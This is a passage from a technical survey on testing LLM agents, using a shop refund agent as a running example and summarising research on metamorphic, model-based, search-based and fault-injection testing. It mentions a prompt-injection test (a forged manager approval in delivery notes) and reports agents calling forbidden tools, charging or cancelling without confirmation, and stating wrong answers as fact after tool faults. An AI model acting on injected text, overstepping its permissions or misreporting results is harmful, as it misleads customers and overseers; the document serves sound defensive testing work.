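Useful pairs of inputs for the refund agent are easy to invent, and testing with them doesn't require anyone to define "appropriate". Changing only the customer's name should not change whether the agent escalates a complaint. Raising the claim from €90 to €110 should add a request for approval. Adding a sentence to the delivery notes that claims a manager has approved a refund should not change any payment, and checking this turns a basic prompt injection test into a metamorphic one.

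An agent may answer the same complaint differently from one run to the next, so a difference between single runs of each version would mean very little. The tester therefore has to run each version many times and compare rates. If the agent escalates 40 of 50 complaints under one name and 28 of 50 under another, the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

Metamorphic tests detect inconsistency well but do little to show whether a consistent decision is a good one. An agent that never escalates anything, for example, treats all names alike and passes the test. Testers therefore also need some cases with known answers. They can also specify the wrong expected effect, because some changes that look harmless matter. A complaint translated into French, for instance, might come from a country with different consumer law.

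### Procedures that already exist

Vague goals are less of an obstacle when the work already follows written rules, as much of the work that companies give to agents does. Banks, hospitals and shops have binding written procedures because they had to tell new employees what to do. Someone who wants to formalise an agent's task can start from those documents.

There is evidence that some requirements can be written this way. Xiao and colleagues turned written procedures from seven settings, including a bank, a library and a healthcare provider, into formulas. They obtained 37 rules from the policy documents of τ²-bench, a test with simulated customers in three service domains. A program can check these rules using only tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out rules that depend on facts in the company's database. Those rules are not vague, and a checker with access to the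 database could handle many of them. The shop's rule that a refund must not exceed what the customer paid is of this kind.

Applied to the shop, the available oracles divide the policy roughly as follows.

| Clause in the shop's policy | What can decide pass or fail |
|---|---|
| Refunds above €100 need an approval for that order and amount | A formula over tool calls |
| Never refund more than the customer paid | A formula with a database lookup |
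| Hand over to a person if the customer threatens legal action | A formula with one condition that a language model decides |
| Treat customers alike, whatever their name | A metamorphic test |
| Escalate when appropriate | An LLM judge, with staff checking a sample |

The objection holds only to the extent that the checkable clauses are the ones that prevent harm. Sometimes they are, as with the approval rule. But all three τ²-bench policies also forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, a rule that is very easy to check but whose violation would seldom hurt anyone. Written procedures also leave some cases to the reader's judgment. An employee who reads that refunds above €100 need approval understands, without being told, that paying €90 twice to avoid approval is cheating. Whoever turns the procedure into formulas has to think of that case and write it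 down.

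## Can tests be derived from a model of the system?

Testers can use a checkable requirement to judge whether a run passed, but they still have to choose which runs to try. Model-based testing generates those runs from a model of the required behaviour, usually a state machine. It suits systems that move between a small number of well-defined states, which describes much of the code around an agent but not the language model inside it.

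### From a state machine to a set of tests

Engineers draw the required behaviour as states and transitions, and give each transition an input, a correct output and a next state. A program then finds paths through the diagram, feeds the inputs along each path to the system, and compares the system's outputs with the correct ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models* (Sanli, Kilincceker and Cetinkaya, 2026) distinguishes an offline mode, in which the program writes the tests in advance, from an online mode, in which it runs them directly on the system. Conversations usually need the online mode, because an agent may ask for an order number earlier or later than a fixed script allows for.

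Where timing matters, the model is a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks. For the emergency brake, the states might be Driving, Alerted, Braking and Stopped. When the obstacle comes within the stopping distance, the automaton moves from Driving to Alerted and sets a clock to zero. It must then reach Braking within 0.3 s. One path through the automaton gives a test in which the car drives at 20 m/s on a dry road, an obstacle appears 33 m ahead, and the car passes if it starts to slow down within 0.3 s.

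Comparing outputs requires a definition of agreement. An implementation conforms to a model if, after every trace that the model allows, it produces only outputs that the model permits at that point. In symbols, for every trace σ of the model M, the implementation I must satisfy

out(I after σ) ⊆ out(M after σ).

Doing nothing counts as an output, so a payment program that does nothing when it should pay does not conform. The definition allows the implementation to do anything after an input that the model leaves out.

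The refund procedure fits into four states:

| No. | State | What happens | Correct response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | A valid claim of up to €100 | Pay | Paying |
| 2 | Open | A valid claim above €100 | Ask a human for approval | Waiting |
| 3 | Open | An invalid claim | Refuse | Closed |
| 4 | Waiting | The approver agrees | Pay | Paying |
| 5 | Waiting | The approver says no | Refuse | Closed |
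| 6 | Waiting | The customer asks again | Explain that the claim is pending | Waiting |
| 7 | Paying | The payment service confirms | Email the customer | Closed |
| 8 | Paying | No confirmation arrives in time | Query the payment's status, without paying again | Paying |

Four tests cover all eight transitions:

| Test | Inputs in order | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | Invalid claim | 3 |
| B | Claim for €80, no confirmation, confirmation | 1, 8, 7 |
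| C | Claim for €150, customer asks again, approval, confirmation | 2, 6, 4, 7 |
| D | Claim for €150, rejection | 2, 5 |

A coverage criterion sets how much of the model the tests must exercise. State coverage is the share of states the tests visit, and transition coverage is the share of transitions they take. Test C alone visits every state but takes only half the transitions, so transition coverage is the more demanding criterion. Covering every pair of consecutive transitions is stricter still. The refund machine has 12 such pairs, and the four tests cover 6. One missing pair is transition 4 followed by transition 8, in which the confirmation is late for a refund that needed approval. Test B checks for a double payment of €80, but no test checks for one of €150. Covering every complete path is impossible, because a customer can ask again any number of times.

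The diagram also omits most combinations of state and input. Four states and eight kinds of input make 32 combinations, and only 8 have a transition. The other 24 include an approval that arrives after the claim has closed. Testers who care about such cases have to add them to the model, usually with "do nothing" as the correct response.

Programs can routinely find the paths. Sanli and colleagues ran GraphWalker, an open-source tool, on models of four systems. For a traffic light controller with 10 states and 18 transitions, a plain random walk took 2,809 steps to cover every transition, and a quicker random strategy took 107. For the largest model, a commercial website with 129 states and 259 transitions, the figures were 20,799 and 1,149, which is still little work for a computer.

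### Why covering the procedure does not cover the agent

Suppose the refund agent has ten tools and makes eight tool calls to settle a claim. There are 10⁸ possible sequences of tools, and trying each once, at one run per second, would take more than three years. This count excludes differences in order numbers, amounts and the wording of emails.

Model-based testing can work for systems with a vast number of possible input sequences, such as brake controllers. Engineers can test a brake controller with far fewer sequences because they assume its next response depends only on its current state and the input, not on how it reached that state. This assumption is reasonable for code that somebody wrote to implement a state diagram. For deterministic state machines, a finite set of tests can prove that the implementation conforms to the model, provided the testers know an upper limit on the number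 of states in the implementation.

A language model doesn't meet the assumption because its next action depends on all the text in its context. A polite customer, an angry customer and a customer whose delivery notes contain a forged approval can all be in the Waiting state, but the agent may treat each differently, and Test C covers only one wording of one conversation.

An agent therefore has parts with a stable model and one part without.

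| Part of the refund agent | What testers can compare it with | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wrapper, the code that turns a tool call into a request to the payment service | The permitted types and ranges of the arguments | A call to pay "about 120" or −120 returns an error |
| Interface between components | A contract on the messages they exchange | Each result goes back to the model with the identifier of the call it answers |
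| Workflow code | The state machine | All 32 combinations of state and input |
| Approval step, if it is in code | The approval records | A call to pay €150 without a matching record never reaches the payment service |
| The language model's choices | No complete model | A sample of conversations |

The shop can choose where to put the approval step. If the €100 rule is only in the agent's instructions, the language model may not follow it. The payment tool can instead look up the approval record and reject any call without one. The rule is then ordinary code, which a few dozen fast tests can check thoroughly.

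### Testing the code around the language model

Engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services have adapted standard software tests to agents in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026). The agent records a trace of every model reply and tool call. A mock that returns prepared replies can replace the language model. Assertions then compare the trace with the expected behaviour, and a failed assertion stops the release. Tests of single components run first, then tests of components working together, and finally tests of the whole agent, which are the slowest and most expensive.

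The first case study is a prototype that helps drivers. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number, and the assertions check that the agent looked up the customer and then called the update tool with that number. Because the test checks the tool call and not the reply, it also works in other languages once somebody translates the customer's message. In another test, prepared replies take the conversation through a greeting and a vehicle diagnosis. The real model takes over when the customer asks for winter tyres, and the assertions check whether it books an appointment. The tests covered 96% of the 136 statements in the agent's code.

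The second case study is an agent that helps engineers find the causes of cloud failures. The tests check that it reads the system's architecture before the error logs, because several services produce similar errors. They also give it mocked tool results with a planted fault, such as a changed firewall rule, and check whether it finds the cause. Kohl and colleagues report that their developers felt diagnosis was faster and testing took less effort, but the study did not compare teams with and without the method.

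Mocking the model makes a test repeatable by removing the least predictable part of the agent. If the mock always replies "call the payment tool with €120", the test can show that the surrounding code passes on €120 correctly, but not that the real model would ask for approval first. The test would still pass if the shop switched to a model that never asks. The 96% statement coverage also describes only the surrounding code, since a language model has no statements to cover. The tests with real replies examine the model's choices, but each run samples only one of its possible answers.

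Developers often leave even the testable code untested. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied ten popular open-source agents and traced which harness code depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool call or decides what to do next. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and 41% of its branches.

Xiong and colleagues also measured a mutation score, which is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail. A program plants these small faults in the code one at a time. For example, it might change "more than €100" to "at least €100" in the refund code. The four tests above would miss this fault despite covering every transition, because they use claims of €80 and €150, and none is exactly €100. The average score across the ten agents was 34%. About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no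 test ran, and another 26% were in code that the tests ran without failing.

These averages combine very different results. Tests of Kimi Code, a coding agent, reached 93% of the relevant lines and a mutation score of 71%, while those of RD-Agent, a research agent, reached 5% and 4%. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's result to reusable test utilities, including fake models and local servers, that follow the contracts between components. A contract specifies the data, state and order of messages that one component may expect from another. Without such utilities, developers must work out these requirements again for each test, and a test whose mock violates them may never reach the code it is meant to check.

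Existing tests also covered error recovery less thoroughly than tool calls. In a sample of 700 decision points, they had tried every outcome for only 18% of those that handle error recovery, compared with 38% of those that handle tool calls. Transition 8 in the refund agent is an error recovery step, and a mistake there pays the customer twice.

Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which gives a language model the relevant contracts and has it write tests for uncovered code. It found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69. This is strong evidence that conventional testing can find real bugs in agents. However, the tool detected only 43 of 250 bugs from the agents' past, though the best general-purpose test generator detected only 2.

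### Choosing conversations from a workflow

Tests of the whole agent need a different measure of coverage, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds that none is widely accepted. One simple measure in *AgentAssay* (2026) is the share of available tools that the tests invoke. A single €5 refund would be enough to count a payment tool as covered, so *AgentAssay* adds four more measures.

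Companies with written procedures can sample test conversations from them. *SAGE* (2026) represents procedures for six customer-service scenarios as decision trees and scores whether the agent followed the correct path. JourneyBench, the benchmark in *Beyond IVR* (2026), turns each procedure into a graph, uses paths through the graph as customer journeys, and varies them by including missing information or tool failures. The graphs contain no loops, so they need a separate step for each time a customer repeats a request.

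A path is harder to test in an agent than in ordinary code, because the tester cannot force the agent to take it. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) extracted graphs from ten multi-agent systems. The graphs show which tools each agent may call and which other agents it may hand over to. A language model then had up to five attempts to write a request that would trigger each connection. In one system, an agent was supposed to pass Spanish speakers to a Spanish-speaking agent. It answered the first three requests itself and handed over only when the fourth explicitly suggested connecting the customer to someone else.

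The generated requests triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool connections and 31 of 41 handovers. A missed case could reflect either a fault in the workflow or a badly worded request. More than half of the missed tool connections were in one system, where many of the supposed tools were handovers that the test program could not call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh also tried to get agents to call forbidden tools, and succeeded for 23 of 248 combinations. These 23 are the most useful result, because each comes with a request that reproduces the problem. The experiment used GPT-4.1-mini, an old and small model, and ran each evaluation once, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

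*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that tests agents without access to their code or procedures. AgentEval first holds 12 to 16 practice conversations with an agent. A language model labels each of the agent's replies with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and the tool connects consecutive activities to form a graph. It then generates tests for the activities in the graph. Many tests lead the conversation to a particular point and then change one step, for example by withdrawing a request just before the agent should ask for confirmation.

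The tests exposed real faults when run on four customer-service agents from τ³-bench, a successor to the benchmark in the previous section. An airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, so when the customer withdrew the request in the next message, it was too late. When a customer asked a telecom agent for the price of extra data, the agent added the data and charged $4 to the bill before answering.

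It is less clear that the graph helped find them. Lin and colleagues compared AgentEval with three simpler ways of generating up to 50 tests per agent, and repeated the experiment five times. The table totals their results for the four agents. A boundary is a point where the agent should check something before continuing.

| Basis for generating tests | Distinct boundaries covered, average per repetition | Runs that exposed a confirmed fault, all repetitions |
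|---|---|---|
| Each activity in the graph | 170 | 43 |
| Practice conversations and a summary of the graph | 151 | 21 |
| Practice conversations alone | 150 | 32 |
| Randomly chosen turns in the practice conversations | 127 | 39 |

Random turns covered the fewest boundaries but exposed nearly as many confirmed faults as the full method (39 versus 43). That difference could easily be chance, because the number of confirmed faults varied a lot between repetitions. Covering more of the graph made the tests more varied, but the experiment gives little reason to use coverage to estimate how many faults remain.

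### Learning the state machine from traces

Engineers can also learn a state machine from a system's behaviour. The L* algorithm checks whether the system accepts particular sequences of inputs, builds a candidate state machine from the results, and then looks for a sequence on which the two disagree, using each disagreement to improve the candidate. *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models* (Zheng, Mok and colleagues, 2024) proposes running L*'s queries on a driving or drone simulator and generating tests from the learned state machine, but its early experiments tested other parts of the plan, not this one. L* needs consistent answers, and an agent may respond differently to the same input each time, so researchers on agents mostly learn from recorded traces.

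In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) learned automata from twelve public datasets, including traces of coding, web-browsing and customer-service agents. They reduced each message to a type of action, such as the name of the tool, and created one state for each type, plus a starting state. The automata had between 7 and 43 states and could follow, on average, at least 99.7% of the steps in traces held back from learning.

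However, a trace's fit to the automaton distinguished failed runs from successful ones no better than chance, because a failing agent mostly makes ordinary moves. On five of the datasets, the automaton also left an average of 0.93 bits of uncertainty about the next action, roughly as much as a choice between two equally likely options. Over eight steps, that is equivalent to a choice among about 2^(0.93 × 8) ≈ 170 equally likely sequences. Agents evidently use only a tiny part of the 10⁸ sequences that ten tools would allow, which makes their usual behaviour easier to sample, but an attacker will look for the unusual ones.

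The state of such an automaton depends only on the latest action, so it can miss violations of the refund rule. Suppose the recorded traces include an approval followed by an order lookup and a €150 payment, and also include lookups in conversations without an approval. Both kinds of lookup lead to the same state, so the automaton accepts a payment after either. Cho and colleagues measured a related error by deleting one step from real traces, which is the same kind of change as skipping an approval. Depending on the dataset, the automaton accepted between 2% and 39% of the altered traces.

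Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the traces of four language models on a customer-service benchmark, and it fitted each of them perfectly. They conclude that the tools and instructions shape the sequence of actions more than the choice of model does. The perfect fit is weak evidence for this, since the automaton was built from all four models' traces. Better evidence is that separate automata for each model shared 80% to 92% of their transitions. Tests based on the common sequences may therefore remain useful when the model changes, although the arguments and wording within each step could differ.

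Other learning methods retain more history. In *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026), a language model first groups an agent's commands and their results into categories. The Alergia algorithm then merges points in the traces only if what follows them looks similar, so two lookups can remain separate states if they lead to different behaviour. The resulting model also gives a probability for each transition. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used these models to explain an agent's strategy, and Cho and colleagues used theirs mainly for prediction. Neither group generated tests from its models.

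Tests derived from a model learned from the agent's own traces need another source for the correct answers. If the agent habitually pays twice when a confirmation is late, the learned state machine will contain the second payment as a normal transition. A state machine written from the shop's policy can show that the second payment is wrong. A learned model is also likely to miss rare behaviour. *ATLAS* learned each model from 20 runs, and something that an agent does once in a hundred runs has a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance of not appearing in any of them.

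## Does automated search for failures work on agents?

In automated search, a program uses earlier results to pick inputs that bring the system closer to failure, whereas a tester who derives tests from a state machine chooses most of them before the first run. Automated search works well on physical systems because the robustness value measures how close each run came to failure. Agents seldom provide such a number, so researchers have had to find substitutes.

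### The falsification loop

Falsification is an automated search for inputs that make a system violate its specification. It runs as a loop:

1. Choose an initial state and an input signal, such as a car's starting speed and the positions of its pedals over time.
2. Simulate the system and record the trace.
3. Compute the robustness value of the trace.
4. If the value is negative, stop, because the trace is a counterexample.
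5. Otherwise, give the value to an optimiser, which proposes the next input, and return to step 2.

In symbols, the optimiser looks for

min over x₀ and u of ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)),

where x₀ is the initial state, u is the input signal, M is the simulator, φ is the formula and ρ is its robustness value. Because ρ is built from minimums and maximums, it has kinks and many local low points, so most tools use optimisers that don't need derivatives.

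*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through the loop on a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The input signal is interpolated smoothly from seven throttle values and three brake values, so the search covers ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a robustness value of +0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and −0.2, which is a counterexample. Because +0.4 is already close to zero, the optimiser should change the first input only a little.

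ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools, measures how many simulations such searches need. Each tool gets ten attempts per requirement, of up to 1,500 simulations each. On 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, random search found a failure in all ten attempts for 12 requirements and in none for 6. For each of the 21, at least one guided tool found a failure in all ten attempts.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, as the optimiser. Its prompt contained the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the ten latest simulations with their robustness values. With a limit of 100 simulations, it ranked first or joint first on 14 of the 21 requirements. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations they took.

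| Requirement | Random search | Best 2025 tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed limit in the first 20 s | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| Car: a rule about gear changes | 1 (923) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| Chasing cars: one of the harder variants | 7 (338) | 10 (111) | 10 (9.0) |
| Neural network controller | 10 (39) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 10 (45) | 0 |

On six requirements, the language model found a counterexample with its first simulation in every attempt. A numerical optimiser has no information before its first simulation, but the language model can draw on general knowledge, such as that a car goes faster with full throttle and no braking. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues hid the names and the formula from a smaller model, it needed an average of 25.2 simulations for the speed limit, compared with 1.4 when they were included. The car benchmark has been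 public for about a decade, so it may also have been in the models' training data. Fewer simulations do not always save time, since GPT-5-mini took about 82 seconds per step on the car.

The language model never found a failure on the gear rule. Gears are whole numbers, so the robustness value stays flat as the inputs change and gives the search no direction. FReaK, the best tool, found a failure in about nine simulations. It did this by fitting an approximate mathematical model to the car and using it to compute promising inputs, but nobody has a comparable model of a refund agent.

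### Likely failures and deliberate faults

Falsification accepts any counterexample, however improbable. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. Ritchie Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding, to find the likeliest ways in which two of them could nearly hit each other. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

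maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

where the s are states, the a are the environment's actions, such as a pedestrian's steps, and E is the set of failures. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the procedure. At each step, a solver chooses the environment's action. The simulator carries it out, lets the system respond, and returns the action's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses rewards based on both to improve the solver's choices.

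Suppose the brake's sensor independently loses one reading in a hundred, and the road is wet one day in twenty. If it takes three lost readings in a row to cause a collision on a dry road, the probability of that path is about one in a million. If a single lost reading is enough on a wet road, the probability is 1/20 × 1/100, or one in 2,000. Adaptive stress testing should return the wet-road collision, which is also the more urgent problem to fix.

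For the refund agent, the method would need the probability of each customer message. A language model can assign a probability to a message, but this is the probability that the model would write it, which may be far from the probability that a customer would.

The search also needs some guidance before it reaches its first failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that rewarding likely actions can teach a solver to take only those actions and never find a failure. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising earlier states and explores from there. In simulations of a car and a crossing pedestrian, it found failures without using the distance between them, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve. A smooth score is therefore helpful but not essential. A tester could try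 the same approach on an agent by saving a conversation partway through and restarting from there, if the databases behind the agent's tools can also be restored.

In fault injection, testers break part of the system on purpose and watch how the rest responds. For example, they might freeze the brake's distance reading for 0.3 s and check whether the car still stops 2 m before the obstacle. The method requires a list of plausible faults, but not a measure of distance between inputs or a smooth score.

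### What the loop needs

Falsification relies on four properties that engineers of physical systems can often take for granted.

| The loop needs | Emergency brake | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with a notion of nearness | A speed of 19 m/s lies between 18 and 20 | Two complaints have no agreed distance |
| A score that falls smoothly towards failure | The smallest gap minus 2 m | "True" or "false" for the approval rule |
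| Cheap runs | Computing time on a simulator | Several paid model calls per conversation |
| Repeatable results | The same disturbances give the same trace | The same complaint can succeed once and fail the next time |

Software can measure how similar two texts are by turning each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists, but similar texts may call for different actions. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banking agent that may raise a card's cash limit only once in 24 hours. If a customer sends the same request twice within that period, the agent should approve the first and refuse the second, even though the two messages have identical embeddings.

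In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met a related problem with a program that edited prompts to provoke unsupported answers. Some edits changed the task as well as the wording. The edited prompts stayed close to the originals, with average similarities of 0.72 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical. But when an expert checked 50 of them, 15 either could no longer be answered from the supplied source or included a request that went beyond it.

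The smooth score is easier to replace, since testers can have an LLM judge grade each reply. When *STELLAR* (2026) tests an in-car assistant, a judge rates each reply on three dimensions chosen after interviews with BMW experts, and a second score measures how well the suggested places match the driver's request. But a search that minimises a judge's score will also find inputs on which the judge is wrong.

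The agent's failure rate over repeated runs is another graded score, and it needs no judge where a formula can decide each run. If one complaint leads to an unapproved payment in 10% of runs and another in 20%, the search should continue from the second. At 5% significance and 80% power, the number of runs needed to tell these rates apart is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196,

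or about 200 runs for each candidate input. *STELLAR* keeps 20 candidates at a time, and measuring 20 candidates this precisely would take about 4,000 runs. At a minute each, one after another, that is nearly three days for a single step of the search. The brake's simulator needs 20 runs for the same step.

Noise therefore slows the search, but a good search can avoid much of the delay. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 50% one takes only about 17 runs per candidate, so a program can discard weak candidates early and use its repetitions on the promising ones. It also doesn't have to rank candidates precisely to find a failure, because a single unapproved payment of €900 is a counterexample however rarely it occurs.

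### Searches on language models and agents

The largest experiment suggests that guiding the search helps. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) reports more than a million tests in 18 configurations, covering the safety of language models, in-car navigation and voice control of vehicle functions. Guided search found substantially more failures than random search in nearly all configurations. A version that also rewarded variety found fewer failures but more types of failure. Developers will often prefer that version's results, since failures caused by the same bug need only one repair.

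Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, obtained a graded score from pass-or-fail tests by counting failures among related questions. Their program arranges test questions in a tree, in which each new question derives from an earlier one. It either moves to a fresh topic or makes a small change to the current question, and it uses web searches and computer code to establish the correct answer. To decide which question to develop next, it computes

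failure rate of the questions derived from it + β·√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of times the program has visited the parent question, n is the number of times it has visited this one, and β sets how much the program explores. Suppose β = 0.5 and N = 20. A question with 5 failures in 10 visits scores 0.5 + 0.27 = 0.77, and a question with no failure in its single visit scores 0.87. The program therefore gives the neglected question another try.

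Huang and colleagues tested 12 language models on questions generated from five existing benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 90% of the generated questions produced a wrong answer, and each question cost less than $0.10. For one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 71% to 90%, compared with 35% to 67% for two earlier methods. On four of the five benchmarks, the rate rose as the search went deeper, as one would expect if questions derived from a failed question also tend to fail. The models only answered questions with known answers. A refund conversation takes many steps, and whether a similar conversation fails may depend on what the database contains.

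*Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2025) tests an agent by holding whole conversations with it. It first reads the agent's code, questions the developer, searches the literature for known problems and lists likely weaknesses. For each weakness, it plays a customer in three conversations. The first has a difficulty of 5.5 out of 10. A judge then scores the agent, and the score raises or lowers the difficulty of the next conversation. A score of 9 out of 10, for example, raises it to 7.6. The aim is to settle at the difficulty where the agent begins to fail.

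Komoravolu and Mrini compared the automated tester with ten professional annotators on a travel planner and an agent that writes encyclopedia articles. The tester took 20 to 30 minutes, whereas the annotators' round took ten days, including scheduling. It tested problems that the annotators had not, such as contradictory requests, but missed problems with the agents' tone, which five annotators criticised in the travel planner and three in the article writer. Its scores are an unreliable guide for a search. When Komoravolu and Mrini removed the tester's code reading and literature search, the article writer's score for citations dropped from 6.0 to 1.7, although the article writer had not changed. The same model also wrote the tests and judged them, and "difficulty" depended on that model's interpretation of the term.

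AdaT², which builds on the AgentEval tool from the previous section, steers away from failed tests. It first holds 24 practice conversations with an agent and extracts policy statements from the agent's replies, such as "all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class". It combines each statement it selects with one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as leaving out a required input. One agent produced 126 statements, which gives 11,466 combinations, of which AdaT² may try at most 400. It favors statements unlike those it has already used, and instructions that have tended to produce usable tests that the agent passes.

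A falsifier would instead reward failures. Lin and colleagues chose to reward passes because a failed test may mean that the agent is faulty, the test is wrong or the judge made a mistake, and a tester without access to the agent's policy cannot tell which. They accept that this choice makes the program less likely to reuse an instruction that has just exposed a real fault.

AdaT² wrote 1,176 tests for four customer-service agents. A language model with access to the agents' policies classified about 970 of them as valid. Fifteen of the valid tests failed, and a human expert confirmed a fault in 12 of those runs. Lin and colleagues also planted faults by rewriting single passages of policy. The tests detected all eight faults in the airline agent but four of eight in the retail agent. One of the missed faults changed the rules for transferring a customer to a person.

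It is doubtful that the learning helped the program find failures. The program needed about 52 attempts to write 50 airline tests, compared with 75 for random choice, but both methods averaged 0.3 valid failing tests per run. The experiment had only three runs per method, because each takes thousands of model calls, and with so few failures it could not have detected a moderate difference.

### The worst case looks worse than it is

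The worst input found in a search will usually look worse than it is. Suppose a tester tries 20 kinds of complaint, runs each 50 times, and the agent's true failure rate is 10% for all of them. By chance, the agent will fail about nine times on average on the worst of the 20, so the tester will report a weak spot with a failure rate of 18% or 19%. Another 50 runs of the same complaint would give about 10%.

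*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder version of this problem, in which a team picks the best of several agent designs and then uses the same results to search for the types of task on which that design loses its advantage. The method divides the tasks into a discovery set and a confirmation set. On the discovery set, a program looks for a rule that weakens the winner's advantage by giving some tasks more weight. The rule may use only facts known before a run, such as the length of the request or the tools it needs. The team then fixes the rule, applies it to the confirmation set and computes error margins that allow for all the planned comparisons. If the weight falls on too few tasks, or the rule changes when the discovery data change slightly, the team makes no claim.

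The test used 80 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with three agent designs and two runs of each task, for a total of 480 conversations. On the discovery tasks, a design that plans ahead and checks its work succeeded 3.75 percentage points more often than the basic design, or three more times in 80 runs. On the confirmation tasks, the difference was zero. With a second language model, a different design did best on the discovery tasks, but the confirmation tasks did not support that result either. The method found no stable weak spot for either model.

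The method needs many tasks to detect a loss reliably. In simulations with 40 confirmation tasks, weighted so unevenly that they gave only as much information as about 20 equally weighted tasks, it detected a real ten-point loss only 4% of the time. With 200 tasks, equivalent to about 100, it detected the loss 40% of the time. Rerunning the same tasks doesn't solve this, because it provides no information about other tasks.

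In most cases, the shop's tester can simply rerun the worst complaint on fresh conversations and report only the new rate. The tester doesn't need this correction to show that a fault exists. If the agent once paid €180 without approval, it can do so, however many inputs the search tried first.

### Faults in tool replies

Fault injection transfers to agents with little change, because a tool's reply is a natural place to insert a fault. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine types of fault, such as a timeout or a reply with missing data. An agent could still solve every task or honestly report it as impossible. A judge compared each final answer with the known correct one. The table shows the results for five of the faults, across all four agents.

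| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Failure admitted or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In the 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents answered correctly 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, and gave a confident wrong answer 6% to 26% of the time. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported a total of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. An agent usually notices an error message, but a shortened table looks like a normal reply. In 91% of the runs where data were missing or garbled, the agents repeated the call no more than once.

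The rate for missing data is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where that fault occurred, it changed nothing, for example because the reply had only one row. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but their evidence is modest. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in wrong answers and the model explained 3.8%, so most of the variation had other causes. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered about equally often, yet Haiku gave confident wrong answers more than three times as often.

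The refund agent would run the same risk if the payment service returned only part of an order's history. If an earlier refund was missing from that history, the agent might issue a second one.

The results of such tests are easy to misread. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a fault that makes an airline's booking tool report success without changing the flight. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, then looks up the booking, which is unchanged. In another, it looks up the unchanged booking first and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. Both runs count as failures, but only the second agent had already seen evidence against its statement.

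He et al. ran 1,191 conversations with injected faults. In 44 of them, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it, but it saw that evidence before first using the information in only 17. The order affects the repair. An agent that uses the information before seeing the evidence needs a rule that makes it check first, while an agent that ignores evidence it has already read has a problem with its reasoning. This problem of order hardly arises for the brake, because its sensors deliver new readings whatever the controller does. An agent sees contrary evidence only if it decides to look, so testers have to record when the evidence arrived as well as whether the agent failed.

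### Bounded disturbances and prompt injection

Engineers can measure the limits of a physical disturbance. In the simulated car, every throttle value lies between 0 and 100 and every brake value between 0 and 325. A search within those limits may still miss a failure, but the limits determine what counts as the worst case, and a longer search covers more of the possibilities.

Prompt injection has no useful limits of this kind. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, far too many to search without a list of the dangerous ones, and nobody has such a list. Ranking the sequences by probability doesn't help either. Adaptive stress testing would give a low rank to a strange sentence in the delivery notes because ordinary customers almost never write it, but a fraudster who discovers that the sentence works will send it every time.

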